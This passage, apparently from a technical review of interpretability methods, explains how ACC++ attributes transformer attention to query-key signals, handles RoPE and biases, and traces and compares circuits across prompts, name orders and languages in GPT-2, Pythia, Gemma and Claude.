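| Contribution | "Sue" | "Mary" | "Aunt" | Relative attention | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
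| "Mary" with "token after Mary" | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.71 |
| Aunt-or-uncle match | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.11 |
| Same at every key | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Signals that favour rivals | 0 | 2.0 | 1.6 | −1.8 | −0.45 |
| Total | 5.8 | 4.8 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 0.37 |

The integrated gradients add up to 0.37, the difference between the weight of 0.705 and the uniform share of 0.333. They always add up to this difference, apart from the error in approximating the integral, so the total has the right sign even where relative attention does not. For the key with a score of 2 against 3 and −8, the total is about −0.06. The aunt-or-uncle match supplies over a quarter of the raw score for "Sue" but gets little of the attribution, because it only helps against the weaker competing key.

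Integrated gradients also help with saturation. When two matches are worth 10 each, the slope at the final weight is nearly zero, so a method based on that slope would give each match almost no credit. Integrated gradients use the slopes along the whole path, over which the weight rises from 0.5 to almost 1, so each match gets half of the increase, or about 0.25.

These numbers still depend on the starting point, because a path from a different one would divide the credit differently. Setting every score to zero is a natural choice, but on the prompt the model never produced that starting point or any of the attention patterns along the path. This dependence matters less for ACC++ than for a method that reports the numbers as explanations, because ACC++ uses them only to decide which candidates to remove first.

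### Removing signals until the weight falls

ACC++ then removes the candidate with the highest attribution, recomputes the weight from the remaining rows, and repeats until the weight is below the threshold. The removed candidates are the explanation. In the "Sue" example, with a threshold of one third, one removal is enough. Without the match between "Mary" and "token after Mary", the scores are 2.8, 4.8 and 2.8, and the weight on "Sue" is 0.11. The aunt-or-uncle match also contributed, but it isn't in the explanation because ACC++ stops once it has found enough signals to account for the attention.

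This way of removing signals may not find the smallest set. In ACC the terms add, but in ACC++ the effect of removing a signal depends on which signals have already been removed. Suppose the target scores 0 and each of two rivals scores −6. Two signals lower the first rival's score, one by 4 and the other by 2, and two other signals each lower the second rival's score by 3. The target's weight is 0.995 and the threshold is 0.5.

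| Signals removed, in order | Scores | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, −6, −6 | 0.995 |
| 4 on the first rival | 0, −2, −6 | 0.879 |
| Then 3 on the second | 0, −2, −3 | 0.844 |
| Then the other 3 on the second | 0, −2, 0 | 0.468 |

ACC++ would stop after removing three signals, although two would be enough. Removing only the two signals that lower the second rival's score gives scores of 0, −6 and 0 and a weight of 0.499. ACC++ takes three because its ranking spreads the removals over both rivals.

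Recomputing the attributions after each removal would fix the problem in this example. Once the signal of 4 was removed, the signal of 2 on the same rival would move to the top of the list. Franco and colleagues tried this but found that it produced worse circuits, so they compute the attributions only once. They don't explain why the circuits were worse.

All four signals in the example work by keeping a rival's score down, and none of them would appear in a list of terms for the target's own score. Encouragingly, ACC++ finds them automatically, which Kamath and colleagues could not yet do with feature pairs.

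### Separate searches on the query and key sides

ACC++ runs the procedure twice for each head and pair of positions, once removing signals only from the query position and once removing them only from the keys. Each search has to bring the attention weight below the threshold by itself.

The two sets of signals are therefore two explanations of the same attention. One can't add their effects because both may include the same match, just as one can't add row and column totals in a table of feature pairs. The two searches may also disagree, with the query-side search choosing signals along one singular vector pair and the key-side search choosing signals along another.

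The key-side search has to cover every key position, because a component can change the target's weight by writing to a rival. The search groups everything a component writes along one direction, at the target and all the rivals, into a single candidate. If a component raises the scores of "Sue" and the first "Mary" by the same amount, these effects mostly cancel within the candidate, so the candidate gets little credit. This is correct for estimating what would happen without the component's output in that direction, but it understates how much the component contributed to the high score of "Sue".

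### How low is low enough?

The results depend on the threshold. A weight of 0.2 is unremarkable with four keys to choose from and striking with 100, so Franco and colleagues multiply each weight by the number of available keys, $m$. The average of this product over a query's keys is always 1. They collected it for all layers, heads and positions in their data and found that most values lay in a bulk of nearly uniform attention, with a long tail of much higher ones. The curve bends at about 2.5 in all three models, so they set the threshold at

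$$\tau = \frac{2.5}{m}$$

The rule is easy to apply, and the bend appears in the same place across models and tasks, but the rule gives strange results when there are very few or very many keys. With two keys the threshold is 1.25, which no weight can reach. With three it is 0.83, so "Sue" would not count as attended to despite getting over 70% of the attention. With 1,000 keys it is 0.0025, so a position could count as attended to with just over 0.25% of the attention, though a head will rarely copy much from such a position. Franco and colleagues used short prompts, where such small thresholds don't arise, and they say the effect of their rule in other settings is unclear.

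### Smaller graphs

Circuit tracing starts from the components that directly affect the output. The search runs on each head among them, then on the heads that wrote the signals it found, and so on back to the input. Each unnecessary signal adds more heads to explain at the next step, so a search that returns fewer of them can make the whole graph considerably smaller.

Franco and colleagues repeated the 2025 experiments with the new search. On all three tasks, the graphs had fewer nodes and edges on average than those from ACC, and each node typically received fewer signals. The circuits performed about as well as before, so most of the missing edges were probably not needed to explain the models' behaviour.

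Some of the reduction may come from ACC++'s looser stopping threshold rather than its better handling of the softmax. ACC removes signals until relative attention reaches zero, which takes the weight down to $1/m$ or lower, while ACC++ stops as soon as the weight is below $2.5/m$. With 20 keys, these thresholds are 0.05 and 0.125. Running ACC++ with a threshold of $1/m$ would show how much of the reduction comes from the looser threshold.

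Most of the signals that ACC++ found use a single singular direction, whereas ACC's typically used more. This too is partly a result of how the methods are designed. In ACC, all the components share one subspace, so every signal can have as many dimensions as that subspace. ACC++ selects directions separately for each component and can leave out unneeded ones. But it could have selected several directions for the same component and usually didn't, which suggests that one direction tends to be enough to carry what matters from one component to one head.

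The selected signals also affect the models' output. When Franco and colleagues removed or strengthened them while the models ran, performance on the indirect object task changed substantially, while the same changes to random signals had much weaker effects. The residual vectors kept nearly the same length and direction, so the edits are unlikely to have worked simply by pushing the models into a state they never normally reach.

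### Redundant signals and redundant heads

There can be more than one smallest possible set of signals. In the example with two rivals, removing both signals on the first rival works exactly as well as removing both on the second. ACC++ returns one set and does not report whether others exist. A signal's absence from a graph is therefore weak evidence that the head did not use it.

Redundancy between heads is a separate difficulty. ACC++ calculates what one head's attention would have been without certain signals in its input, holding the rest of the model fixed. In a running model, later heads can compensate, as Kamath and colleagues suspected they did in Haiku. So even when the calculation for each head is correct, the output may barely change, because another head has copied the same information.

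## Positional terms and biases

A head can favour a token for its position as well as its content. Kamath and colleagues left position out when they traced "Aunt Sally", but some heads attend to the previous token almost regardless of what it is. GPT-2 adds position to the residual stream, so the methods described so far capture it like any other information, while most newer models use rotary position embedding (RoPE). RoPE acts after the head has computed its query and key, so the two residual vectors alone don't determine the score.

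### Learned positions in GPT-2

GPT-2 has a learned vector for each position in its context window and adds it to the token's embedding before the first layer. If $t$ is the token's vector and $p$ the position's, then, leaving normalisation and biases aside, a first-layer score has four terms:

$$s_{qk} = t_q^\top W_{QK}\, t_k + t_q^\top W_{QK}\, p_k + p_q^\top W_{QK}\, t_k + p_q^\top W_{QK}\, p_k$$

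*Momentum Attention* (2026) gives the same four terms for models whose position vectors follow fixed sine waves. The last term depends only on the two positions. If a head's weights make this term large whenever the key comes just before the query, the head will tend to attend to the previous token, whatever the words are. Each of the two mixed terms combines the word on one side with the position on the other, so it can raise the score for particular pairings of word and position.

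The position vectors stay in the residual stream, so later heads can read them too, and earlier components can add more positional information. A dictionary may contain positional features, or a singular vector may line up with one, and their terms count towards the score like any others. In the Othello model, for example, position embeddings helped a head distinguish black moves from white ones.

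### A different QK matrix at each distance

RoPE divides each query and key into two-dimensional blocks and rotates every block by an angle proportional to the token's position. With a head dimension of $d$, block $r$ turns by $\omega_r = \theta^{-2r/d}$ radians per token, where $r$ runs from 0 to $d/2 - 1$ and the base $\theta$ is often 10,000. In a 64-dimensional head with this base, the fastest block completes a turn in about six tokens and the slowest in about 47,000.

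Let $R_p$ be the matrix that rotates all the blocks by their angles for position $p$. If the query is at position $p$ and the key is $\Delta$ tokens earlier, the score is

$$s_{qk} = (R_p W_Q x_q)^\top (R_{p-\Delta} W_K x_k) = x_q^\top W_Q^\top R_p^\top R_{p-\Delta} W_K\, x_k = x_q^\top \big(W_Q^\top R_{-\Delta} W_K\big)\, x_k$$

Rotating back by $p$ and forward by $p - \Delta$ leaves a rotation by $-\Delta$, which depends only on the distance between the positions. The matrix in brackets, $W_{QK}^{(\Delta)}$, replaces the single QK matrix, and the head has a different one for each distance. For any one pair of positions, the score is still bilinear, so the expansion into feature pairs stays exact if it uses the matrix for that distance. Kamath and colleagues note this in a footnote and add that the scores then reflect positional information that the residual stream does not contain.

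A single block shows what changes. Suppose the query's part of the block is $(q_1, q_2)$ and the key's is $(k_1, k_2)$. As *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) writes it, the block adds

$$a\cos(\omega\Delta) + b\sin(\omega\Delta), \qquad a = q_1k_1 + q_2k_2, \quad b = q_1k_2 - q_2k_1$$

to the score. If both parts are $(2, 0)$, they are perfectly aligned, with $a = 4$ and $b = 0$. The contribution then depends on the distance and on how fast the block turns:

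| Distance in tokens | 0.5 radians per token | 0.01 radians per token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 4.00 |
| 6 | −3.96 | 3.99 |
| 13 | 3.91 | 3.97 |

In the fast block, the same match raises the score at distance 0, hardly affects it at distance 3 and lowers it heavily at distance 6. In the slow block, the match's effect barely changes over these distances. A feature pair usually spans many blocks, so its contribution is a sum of such waves and depends on distance. A coefficient read from the weights of a RoPE model therefore means little without a stated distance.

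The sine term lets a contribution peak somewhere other than distance 0. If a block turns by 1 radian per token and the key's part is 1 radian ahead of the query's, the contribution is $4\cos(\Delta - 1)$, which peaks at 4 at distance 1 and is 2.16 at distances 0 and 2. Previous-token heads seem to work this way. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) reports that the share of a head's rotary interaction that depends on direction, as the sine term does, correlates with how strongly the head attends to the previous token. The correlations are 0.53 and 0.42 in two Pythia models and 0.50 in a Llama model.

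The height of each wave and the place where it peaks both depend on what the two tokens contain. *LLM Biases* (2026) concludes that this makes it hard to separate the score cleanly into one factor for content and another for position, so it studies keys with identical content instead.

### Content and position in trained heads

Researchers have made more progress by asking which blocks a head relies on. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) found that Gemma 7B mostly uses slow blocks, but some of its positional heads rely on the fastest ones. *AdaRoPE* (2026) shows that in small models trained on synthetic tasks, the main contributions move to slower blocks as the window a head must cover widens from 1 to 512 tokens.

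*Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) defines positional and symbolic behavior for any head by what happens to its scores when the key vectors trade places. A head acts positionally if each position keeps its score, and symbolically if each score moves with its key vector. Urrutia and colleagues prove that the closer a head comes to doing both, the smaller the variance of its scores must be, so a head that does both perfectly gives every earlier token the same score.

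One study gave Gemma 2 2B a list of 256 people and their favourite colours, followed by a question about one person. It then swapped blocks of the list to test whether attention stayed in place (positional) or followed the content (symbolic). Heads in early layers were mostly positional, and those in late layers were more symbolic. When the study treated each RoPE block as a small head of its own, slow blocks acted symbolically and faster ones positionally. Some of the very fastest scored high on both measures because their attention was almost uniform.

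Shi, Yin and Li (2026), in *Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling*, intervene on each block in two ways and measure how much a head's attention pattern changes. One intervention deletes the block's contribution to the head's scores. The other keeps the contribution but removes the block's rotation, so the query and key interact as they would at distance 0. In Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models, heads that retrieve information relied mostly on slow blocks, and removing the rotation of those blocks made little difference. Other heads relied on a band of moderately slow blocks and on the faster ones, where the rotation did matter. Many heads combined the two patterns.

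Part of this agreement follows from how RoPE works. A block that barely rotates over the length of a prompt cannot respond to distance, so it has to look symbolic, and stopping its rotation can have little effect. A faster block can be positional only if its key parts are nearly the same for every token, since otherwise the scores would depend on content. Urrutia and colleagues saw this in a one-head model that they trained to return the symbol at a requested position. The keys settled on a single direction, while the queries spread around the circle according to the position requested. One block of a Gemma head showed a similar arrangement.

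Whether a block counts as slow or fast also depends on the length of the text. Shi and colleagues trained models with 380 million parameters on sequences of 2,048 tokens, using two RoPE bases. With both bases, the band lay in blocks that take roughly 2,650 to 4,100 tokens to complete a turn. With sequences of 4,096 tokens, the band moved to a block that takes about 6,300. When they stopped only the two blocks in this band from turning in one trained model, average accuracy on retrieval tasks fell from 27.7% to 21.6%, while accuracy on short commonsense questions hardly changed. A block that seems to carry only content in a 30-token prompt may therefore carry position in a long document.

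The effect of distance depends on the pair of components, so the same query-side component can interact most strongly at different distances with different key-side components. Bushnaq and colleagues plotted the interaction of each pair of subcomponents in one layer against distance, and found that some curves are nearly flat while others change strongly. The query subcomponent that makes heads attend to recent tokens also interacts with a key subcomponent for punctuation, line breaks and other boundaries. This interaction is strongest further back. One head can attend to boundaries many tokens away, and others only to nearby ones.

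Some tasks require a head to use both content and position. Urrutia and colleagues prove that a simple one-head model cannot find the latest of several occurrences of a symbol if the head is purely positional or purely symbolic. A head with two blocks can do it if one block does not rotate and the other rotates slowly. A head would need much the same combination to attend from "Sally" to the nearest title.

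With RoPE, the residual stream can still carry positional information. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier ones, and a model can use this asymmetry to compute roughly where a token is. Two of the query subcomponents that Bushnaq and colleagues found respond mainly to tokens just after the first one, and three key subcomponents matter mainly on the first few tokens. *Retrieval and competition* (2026) measures the effects of both the rotation and the residual stream in one protein-model head that scores the first position differently from the rest. The query's length accounts for 39% of the difference and its direction for 61%. A rotation cannot change a vector's length, so the 39% must come from the residual stream.

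### One matrix per distance or one for all

An SVD of the QK matrix is harder to use when the matrix changes with the distance between query and key. For ACC, Franco and Crovella computed a separate matrix and SVD for each distance, so a 100-token prompt in a model with 144 heads can require 14,400 SVDs instead of 144. The singular vectors also differ between key positions, which is a particular problem for ACC++ because it follows what a component writes along one direction across all the keys at once.

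Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, explain how ACC++ avoids this by moving the rotation into the token vectors. The aim is to find a matrix $M_p$ such that multiplying the residual vector by $M_p$ and then by $W_Q$ gives the same result as multiplying it by $W_Q$ and then rotating. They use the pseudoinverse $W_Q^+$, which undoes $W_Q$ as far as possible. If $W_Q$ has full rank, meaning that its rank equals the head dimension, then $W_Q W_Q^+ = I$. Setting $M_p = W_Q^+ R_p W_Q$ gives

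$$W_Q M_p x_q = W_Q W_Q^+ R_p W_Q x_q = R_p W_Q x_q$$

as required. With $N_p = W_K^+ R_p W_K$ on the key side, the score becomes

$$s_{qk} = (M_p x_q)^\top\, W_Q^\top W_K\, (N_{p-\Delta}\, x_k)$$

The matrix in the middle is the same for all positions, so each head needs only one SVD. Relative attention also works as before, because the same matrix now connects the query to every key, so one can average the keys' transformed vectors.

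The full-rank assumption is necessary because a rotation could otherwise turn the query towards a direction that $W_Q$ cannot produce, and no change to the residual vector would have the same effect. Even with full rank, the pseudoinverse can magnify rounding errors if $W_Q$ is nearly rank-deficient. The condition number, the ratio of a matrix's largest singular value to its smallest, measures this risk. Franco and colleagues report condition numbers below 1,000 for every head in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, and usually far below. Single-precision arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so losing at most three is tolerable.

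*Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View*, a short companion note, describes the step as rotating and then projecting. This picture is helpful, but $M_p$ is not strictly a rotation, because it removes everything the head doesn't use and can stretch the vector if $W_Q$ scales some directions more than others.

*SAKI-RoPE* (2026), a method for compressing keys, instead averages over all the distances in a context. Fast-rotating blocks complete many cycles over those distances, so the average treats every direction within them alike. This suits a compact index, but it discards the precise angles that a previous-token head depends on.

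### What the fixed matrix leaves out

Folding leaves the scores unchanged but changes what the terms mean. The fixed matrix $W_Q^\top W_K$ is the head's matrix at distance 0, so its singular vectors describe how a token matches itself or a hypothetical token at the same position. A feature pair with $a = 0$ and a large $b$ in every block has a coefficient of zero in this matrix, even if it dominates the score a few tokens away. The folded terms still sum to the correct score, but that match may not correspond to any pair of singular vectors.

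The directions that the head reads from a token also depend on the token's position. On the query side, the component along singular vector $u_n$ is $(M_p x_q)^\top u_n = x_q^\top (M_p^\top u_n)$, so the direction in the original residual stream is $M_p^\top u_n$, which changes with $p$. The division of the score among singular vector pairs depends on the tokens' absolute positions, even though the total score depends on position only through the distance between the tokens.

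For example, take a two-dimensional head with a single block that turns by 0.5 radians per token. Let $W_Q$ be the identity and let $W_K$ double the first coordinate. The fixed matrix has singular values of 2 and 1, with the coordinate axes as its singular vectors. A token whose residual vector is $(1, 0)$ gives itself a score of 2 wherever it stands:

| Position | First singular vector pair | Second singular vector pair | Score |
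|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.99 | 2.00 |

Moving the token by three places transfers almost the whole score from one pair to the other, although the head does the same thing in both cases. Two identical passages at different places in a prompt could therefore produce different lists of signals. Leaving the query as it is and rotating each key back by its distance from the query would avoid this. The scores would be the same and the terms would depend only on distance, though the key-side directions would still vary with it. In slow blocks the problem is small with either version, so signals that carry content should be more stable than signals that carry position.

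### Alignment in a toy model with RoPE

The argument that singular vectors align with features relied on each head having one QK matrix. Franco and colleagues therefore added RoPE to their toy model, with 16 tokens of context and a base of 100. The head has five blocks, which rotate by about 1, 0.398, 0.158, 0.063 and 0.025 radians per token. It has to respond to three pairs of features equally at every distance. A fourth pair should add $21\cos(0.398\,\Delta)$ at a distance of $\Delta$ tokens when both of its features are fully present. This term matches the rotation rate of the second-fastest block and repeats about every 16 tokens.

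After training, the features in all four pairs aligned with singular vectors of the distance-zero matrix. The three pairs that ignore distance ended up in the three slowest blocks, and the fourth ended up in the block that matches its frequency. Franco and colleagues explain that any other block would give the fourth pair the wrong wavelength. The other three pairs would ideally be in a block that does not rotate, but a slow one is close enough over 16 tokens.

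This test is favourable because the fourth pair has exactly one of the head's own frequencies and its wave peaks at distance 0, the only distance the matrix describes. A pair for attending to the previous token would peak at distance 1, but the toy model did not include one. Franco and colleagues call the study preliminary. They had also found sparse singular-vector terms in Pythia, which uses RoPE, but Pythia rotates only some of each head's dimensions, so it differs less from the case without RoPE.

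### Query and key biases

Some models, including GPT-2 and Pythia, add a constant vector to every query and another to every key. Without RoPE, the score then has four terms:

$$(W_Q x_q + b_Q)^\top (W_K x_k + b_K) = x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k + x_q^\top W_Q^\top b_K + b_Q^\top W_K x_k + b_Q^\top b_K$$

ACC absorbs the biases into an enlarged matrix by adding a coordinate equal to 1, as Franco and Crovella's 2024 method did. The singular vectors of this matrix then mix the biases with the content. They also depend on the coordinate's value, which is arbitrary. Setting it to 10 and dividing the biases by 10 would leave every score unchanged but could change the singular vectors.

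ACC++ uses the pseudoinverse again. The shift $c_Q = W_Q^+ b_Q$ satisfies $W_Q c_Q = b_Q$, so adding it to the residual vector has the same effect as adding the bias to the query. With $c_K = W_K^+ b_K$ for the key, the score is

$$s_{qk} = (x_q + c_Q)^\top\, W_{QK}\, (x_k + c_K)$$

The matrix keeps its original size, and its singular vectors no longer depend on the biases. For a model with both biases and RoPE, one adds the shifts before applying $M_p$ and $N_{p-\Delta}$.

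Two of the four terms do not affect attention weights in GPT-2. The product of the query and the key bias, $x_q^\top W_Q^\top b_K$, and the product of the two biases each add the same amount to the score of every key, so the softmax cancels them.

With RoPE, the same two terms become

$$x_q^\top W_Q^\top R_{-\Delta}\, b_K \qquad \text{and} \qquad b_Q^\top R_{-\Delta}\, b_K$$

and both vary with distance. Suppose the query and the key bias are the aligned pair in the fast block from the earlier table. They add 0.28 to the score of a key three tokens back and −3.96 to that of a key six tokens back. After division by 8, this difference of 4.24 gives the nearer key about 1.7 times as much attention, all else being equal. Franco and colleagues prove that two sets of scores give the same attention weights only if they differ by a constant, so the softmax cannot remove a term like this one. The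 same applies to a sparse autoencoder's decoder bias, whose products with query features can help to decide where a head attends in a RoPE model.

These terms give a head a simple way to attend by position. The product of the two biases gives it a fixed preference for certain distances, and the product of the query with the key bias lets the current token change that preference. A model without biases can get the same effect from anything that is present in almost every key. In Bushnaq and colleagues' model, the key-side subcomponent behind attention to recent tokens appears to have this effect. The model needs it on 99.8% of tokens.

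## Tracing whole circuits and comparing them across prompts

A head's attention usually depends on signals written by earlier heads, whose own attention also needs explaining. Explaining each of these heads in turn produces a circuit. Franco and colleagues build circuits this way with ACC++, working back from the components that directly promote the right answer.

The result is a graph for one prompt, in which each node is a component at one position and each edge is a signal along one singular direction. Tracing a prompt takes 5–10 seconds in GPT-2 small and about a minute in Gemma-2 2B, so researchers can trace thousands of prompts separately and compare the circuits.

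Franco and colleagues checked their circuits against ones that earlier researchers had found by patching, and report high overlap, with precision and recall similar to those of the original ACC. This overlap is harder to interpret than the earlier finding that removing the signals changes task performance, because a reference circuit describes a whole task. If different prompts use different circuits, a correct trace of one prompt should not match the reference circuit perfectly.

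### A trace for one factual question

Gemma-2 2B completes "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the trace, the embedding of "Dallas" supplies signals that identify the city. One head moves information about "state" to "containing", and a later step matches "containing" with "Dallas" and adds a signal there labeled "predictable continuations". Head 16.3 (head 3 in layer 16) connects "capital" with "is".

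MLP 17 then writes a signal at "is", the last position, that makes head 18.5 attend to "Dallas". The signal's label mentions geographic associations. The head moves information from "Dallas" to "is", where this information promotes "Austin" and is reinforced by MLPs 18 and 21 and head 22.0. A graph with frozen attention could show that information moved from "Dallas" to "is", but not that MLP 17 caused head 18.5 to attend to "Dallas".

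ACC++ does not follow signals through MLPs, so we can't tell from the trace whether MLP 17 wrote that signal in response to "capital", to "state" or to both. Franco and colleagues' account of the trace has no step that identifies the state as Texas. The model may identify the state inside an MLP, or it may associate Dallas with Austin directly.

This gap can cover much of a computation. In another example, Gemma completes a French translation of "Mary gave me a book and a card" with "carte". Having the English sentence in the prompt raises the probability of "carte" from about 8% to 99%. Two heads attend from the French "une" to the English "card", and neither appears in the trace for the runner-up, "lettre". But these two heads supply only about 19% of the direct contributions to "carte", while four MLPs supply 67%.

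### Labelling signals automatically

A circuit in GPT-2 small has about 150 edges on average, too many to interpret by hand for every prompt. Franco and colleagues adapted a method for labelling sparse autoencoder features. A signal on one side does not determine what it matches on the other, so they first compute its best partner. For a query-side signal with unit direction $p$, this is

$$r = \frac{W_{QK}^\top p}{\lVert W_{QK}^\top p \rVert}$$

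If $p$ is a single singular vector, $r$ is the singular vector paired with it. The method then searches 10,000 documents for pairs of tokens with a high value of $(x_q^\top p)(r^\top x_k)$. A language model reads the 40 highest-scoring examples and writes a short label. A second language model judges whether the label fits each of 40 examples, 20 from the top of the list and 20 chosen at random. A label passes if the judge accepts it significantly more often for the top examples than for the random ones, after a correction for testing many labels.

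| Model | Signals | Median accuracy of the judge | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 13,406 | 0.70 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 15,316 | 0.65 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 22,223 | 0.60 | 31% |

The signals come from 100 prompts for indirect object identification. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5, and sparse autoencoder features reached 0.76 in earlier work. ACC++ signals come fairly close to 0.76 in GPT-2, without any training to separate features.

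The test is easy to pass, as Franco and colleagues acknowledge when they describe it as a way to distinguish signal from noise. Suppose the judge accepts a label for 17 of the top examples and 10 of the 20 random ones. The p-value is about 0.02, which is enough to pass in a layer where most labels pass, even though the label also fits half of the random examples. The median precision and recall suggest that the judge typically accepts around 8 random examples in GPT-2 and around 12 in Gemma.

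The test also takes its 20 top examples from the 40 that the first model used to write the label, so passing does not show that the label predicts new cases. Passing also does not show that the label describes what the signal does on the traced prompt, where the signal may be much weaker than in the top examples.

The labels in the Dallas trace did not go through this test. For circuits they studied individually, Franco and colleagues used a stronger model to write the labels, then chose the main paths by inspection, with help from Claude. We should treat phrases like "predictable continuations" as suggestions about what a signal means. The evidence that the signal affected attention doesn't depend on its label.

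### Two orders of names

To see how circuits vary, Franco and colleagues wrote 3,000 prompts for indirect object identification, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders. The right answer is the first name in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to" and the second name in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to".

They traced every prompt that the model answered correctly and treated each circuit as a set whose members are edges paired with singular directions. The distance between circuits $A$ and $B$ is

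$$d(A, B) = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two circuits have 150 members each and share 100, their union has 200 members and the distance between them is 0.5. A clustering algorithm then repeatedly merges the closest groups.

In GPT-2 small, the circuits form two distinct clusters, one for each order of names, with no clear grouping by wording. In Pythia-160M, they form many smaller clusters that follow the wording. Gemma-2 2B shows neither pattern clearly. The templates generally separate best when the comparison includes singular directions, less well when it includes only edges, and worst when it includes only components.

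The Pythia result may partly reflect how ACC++ handles RoPE. The signals it finds depend on the tokens' absolute positions, and different wordings put the names at different positions. GPT-2's split is easier to interpret because GPT-2 does not use RoPE and swapping the names leaves the rest of the prompt in place.

Franco and colleagues compared the two clusters in GPT-2 by choosing the most typical circuit from each and adding up the signals that reach each head. Many heads received similar signals in both circuits. But for head 9.9, which copies a name to the output, the cosine similarity between the two circuits was negative for query-side signals and near zero for key-side signals.

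When the answer comes second, four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal labelled as the second item in a parallel pair, and head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the final "to". Head 9.9 then attends from "to" to "Kelly". The text that most strongly activates this signal includes "ballY" after "ballX" in code and "IRS-2" after "IRS-1" in a passage about proteins, and has little to do with people. When the answer comes first, the signals have vaguer labels, such as tokens that repeat or mirror an earlier element. In both circuits, proper-noun signals on the name and on "to" also help head 9.9 attend to the name.

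Franco and colleagues conclude that the same head performs the same function through different mechanisms. Part of the difference could instead be one mechanism with two settings. For example, Merullo and colleagues' directions for which name to avoid could switch head 9.9 from one name to the other. Opposite settings of such a direction would produce a negative similarity, but that alone would not separate the clusters, because the distance ignores the sign of a signal. The circuits must also differ in which edges or directions they use.

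Franco and colleagues compared two Pythia circuits, one for a prompt containing "were working at the store" and one for a prompt containing "were commuting to the station". The circuits were very similar, but head 4.5 was active in an additional place in the second. The second prompt contains "to" twice, and the extra step may help the model tell the two occurrences apart.

### How general is the variation?

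Other studies using patching-based methods also find that circuits depend on the prompt. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested whether a circuit found on one variant of a task could account for the model's behaviour on the others. In fewer than half of the cases, it could do so for all of them. In all three models tested, some pairs of indirect object variants had circuits that did not work on each other's prompts, but no pairs of arithmetic variants did. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found little overlap between circuits for different templates and suggests that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because one can always write another template.

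But rewording does not always change a circuit much. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the Qwen2.5-7B circuits for the original and reworded instructions of one task shared 74.9% of their edges. Two circuits from different halves of the same data shared only 65–70%.

Part of the disagreement may come from describing circuits at different levels of detail. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits of heads and whole MLPs with circuits of individual MLP neurons, across six tasks and five models. The coarser circuits were consistent within a task but not specific to it, since removing another task's circuit did about as much damage as removing the task's own. The neuron circuits were more specific but much less consistent. Similarly, ACC++ traces of two prompts can contain the same heads but different signals between those heads.

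### Four languages

Franco and colleagues found this combination of shared heads and different signals when they translated the name task into Spanish, French and Portuguese. They traced mGPT, a multilingual language model, on 800 prompts with four wordings and both orders of names. Mostly the same heads and MLPs were active in every language, but the circuits grouped first by name order and then, within each order, by language. In Gemma-2 2B, the circuits grouped by language but not by name order.

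Spanish and Portuguese circuits mixed more than the others, which suggested that related languages share more signals. To test this, Franco and colleagues averaged the distance between circuits for matching prompts in each pair of languages and compared it with distances from URIEL+, a database of language characteristics. In mGPT, circuit distance had a correlation of 0.83 with syntactic distance and 0.88 with genetic distance, which measures common ancestry. In Gemma, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.84. Gemma's circuit distances did not correlate significantly with the database's four other measures, which include geography and speech sounds.

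Four languages give only six pairs, and these pairs are not independent. Three of them include English, and the other three are between Romance languages. A high correlation could therefore reflect little more than the difference between English and the rest. Related languages also share vocabulary and word order, so their prompts are more alike. Franco and colleagues call the result suggestive, and a larger set of languages with several from each family would test it better.

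### What the same heads do in ordinary text

Comparing prompts for one task doesn't show what a head does in other contexts. Luger and colleagues at Anthropic built *HeadVis*, a tool that displays where a head attends across a broad sample of text. They used it to re-examine heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier studies had described on specific tasks.

One head attends to the correct option in multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated it most strongly contained such a question. In texts about classifying sentiment and in a dialogue between two speakers, it paired other features similarly. The key-side features represented content that the model had marked as relevant, and the query-side features represented that the model was about to produce that content. The "correct answer" feature is nearly orthogonal to these other relevance features in the residual stream, but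 the head's key weights map them close together.

The multiple-choice description therefore seems to be correct but to cover only a narrow part of a broader role. Luger and colleagues lean towards this view, but they looked at only a handful of examples. They also have not described the role precisely enough to predict where the head will attend in new text.

Knowing a head's roles may still not be enough to predict its attention. For the head that handles line breaks, long words and years, the QK attributions for years pair a feature for "1" with a feature for the three digits that follow, which seems to cover every year from 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, a limit that attributions on individual examples had not revealed.

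A third case shows why the tokens alone can mislead. The head that attends from a country to a city outside it also attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". The largest feature pair was an Ivory Coast feature on the query side and a Zambia feature on the key side. Luger and colleagues traced the Zambia feature to an earlier head, which had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written the feature at "a".

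They then replaced "Ivory Coast" with other names. The attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08 with "Zambia" and to 0.10 with "Lusaka", the Zambian capital. The median for the 51 other African countries was 0.27. This supports the idea that the head avoids places that belong together, but it doesn't explain why Ivory Coast attracts about three times as much attention as a typical country.

Luger and colleagues examined one query position and one key position at a time, so their approach would miss rules that depend on which other keys are present. For example, a head could attend to one kind of token when it is present and to another kind otherwise, by giving the first kind higher scores. ACC++ takes the competing keys into account, but only for the prompt it traces.

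### Following credit through MLPs

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) presents UNPACK, a method that traces circuits through MLPs as well as attention. It treats both as selecting from a list of values. A head selects among positions by attention weight, and an MLP selects among neurons by activation. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream.

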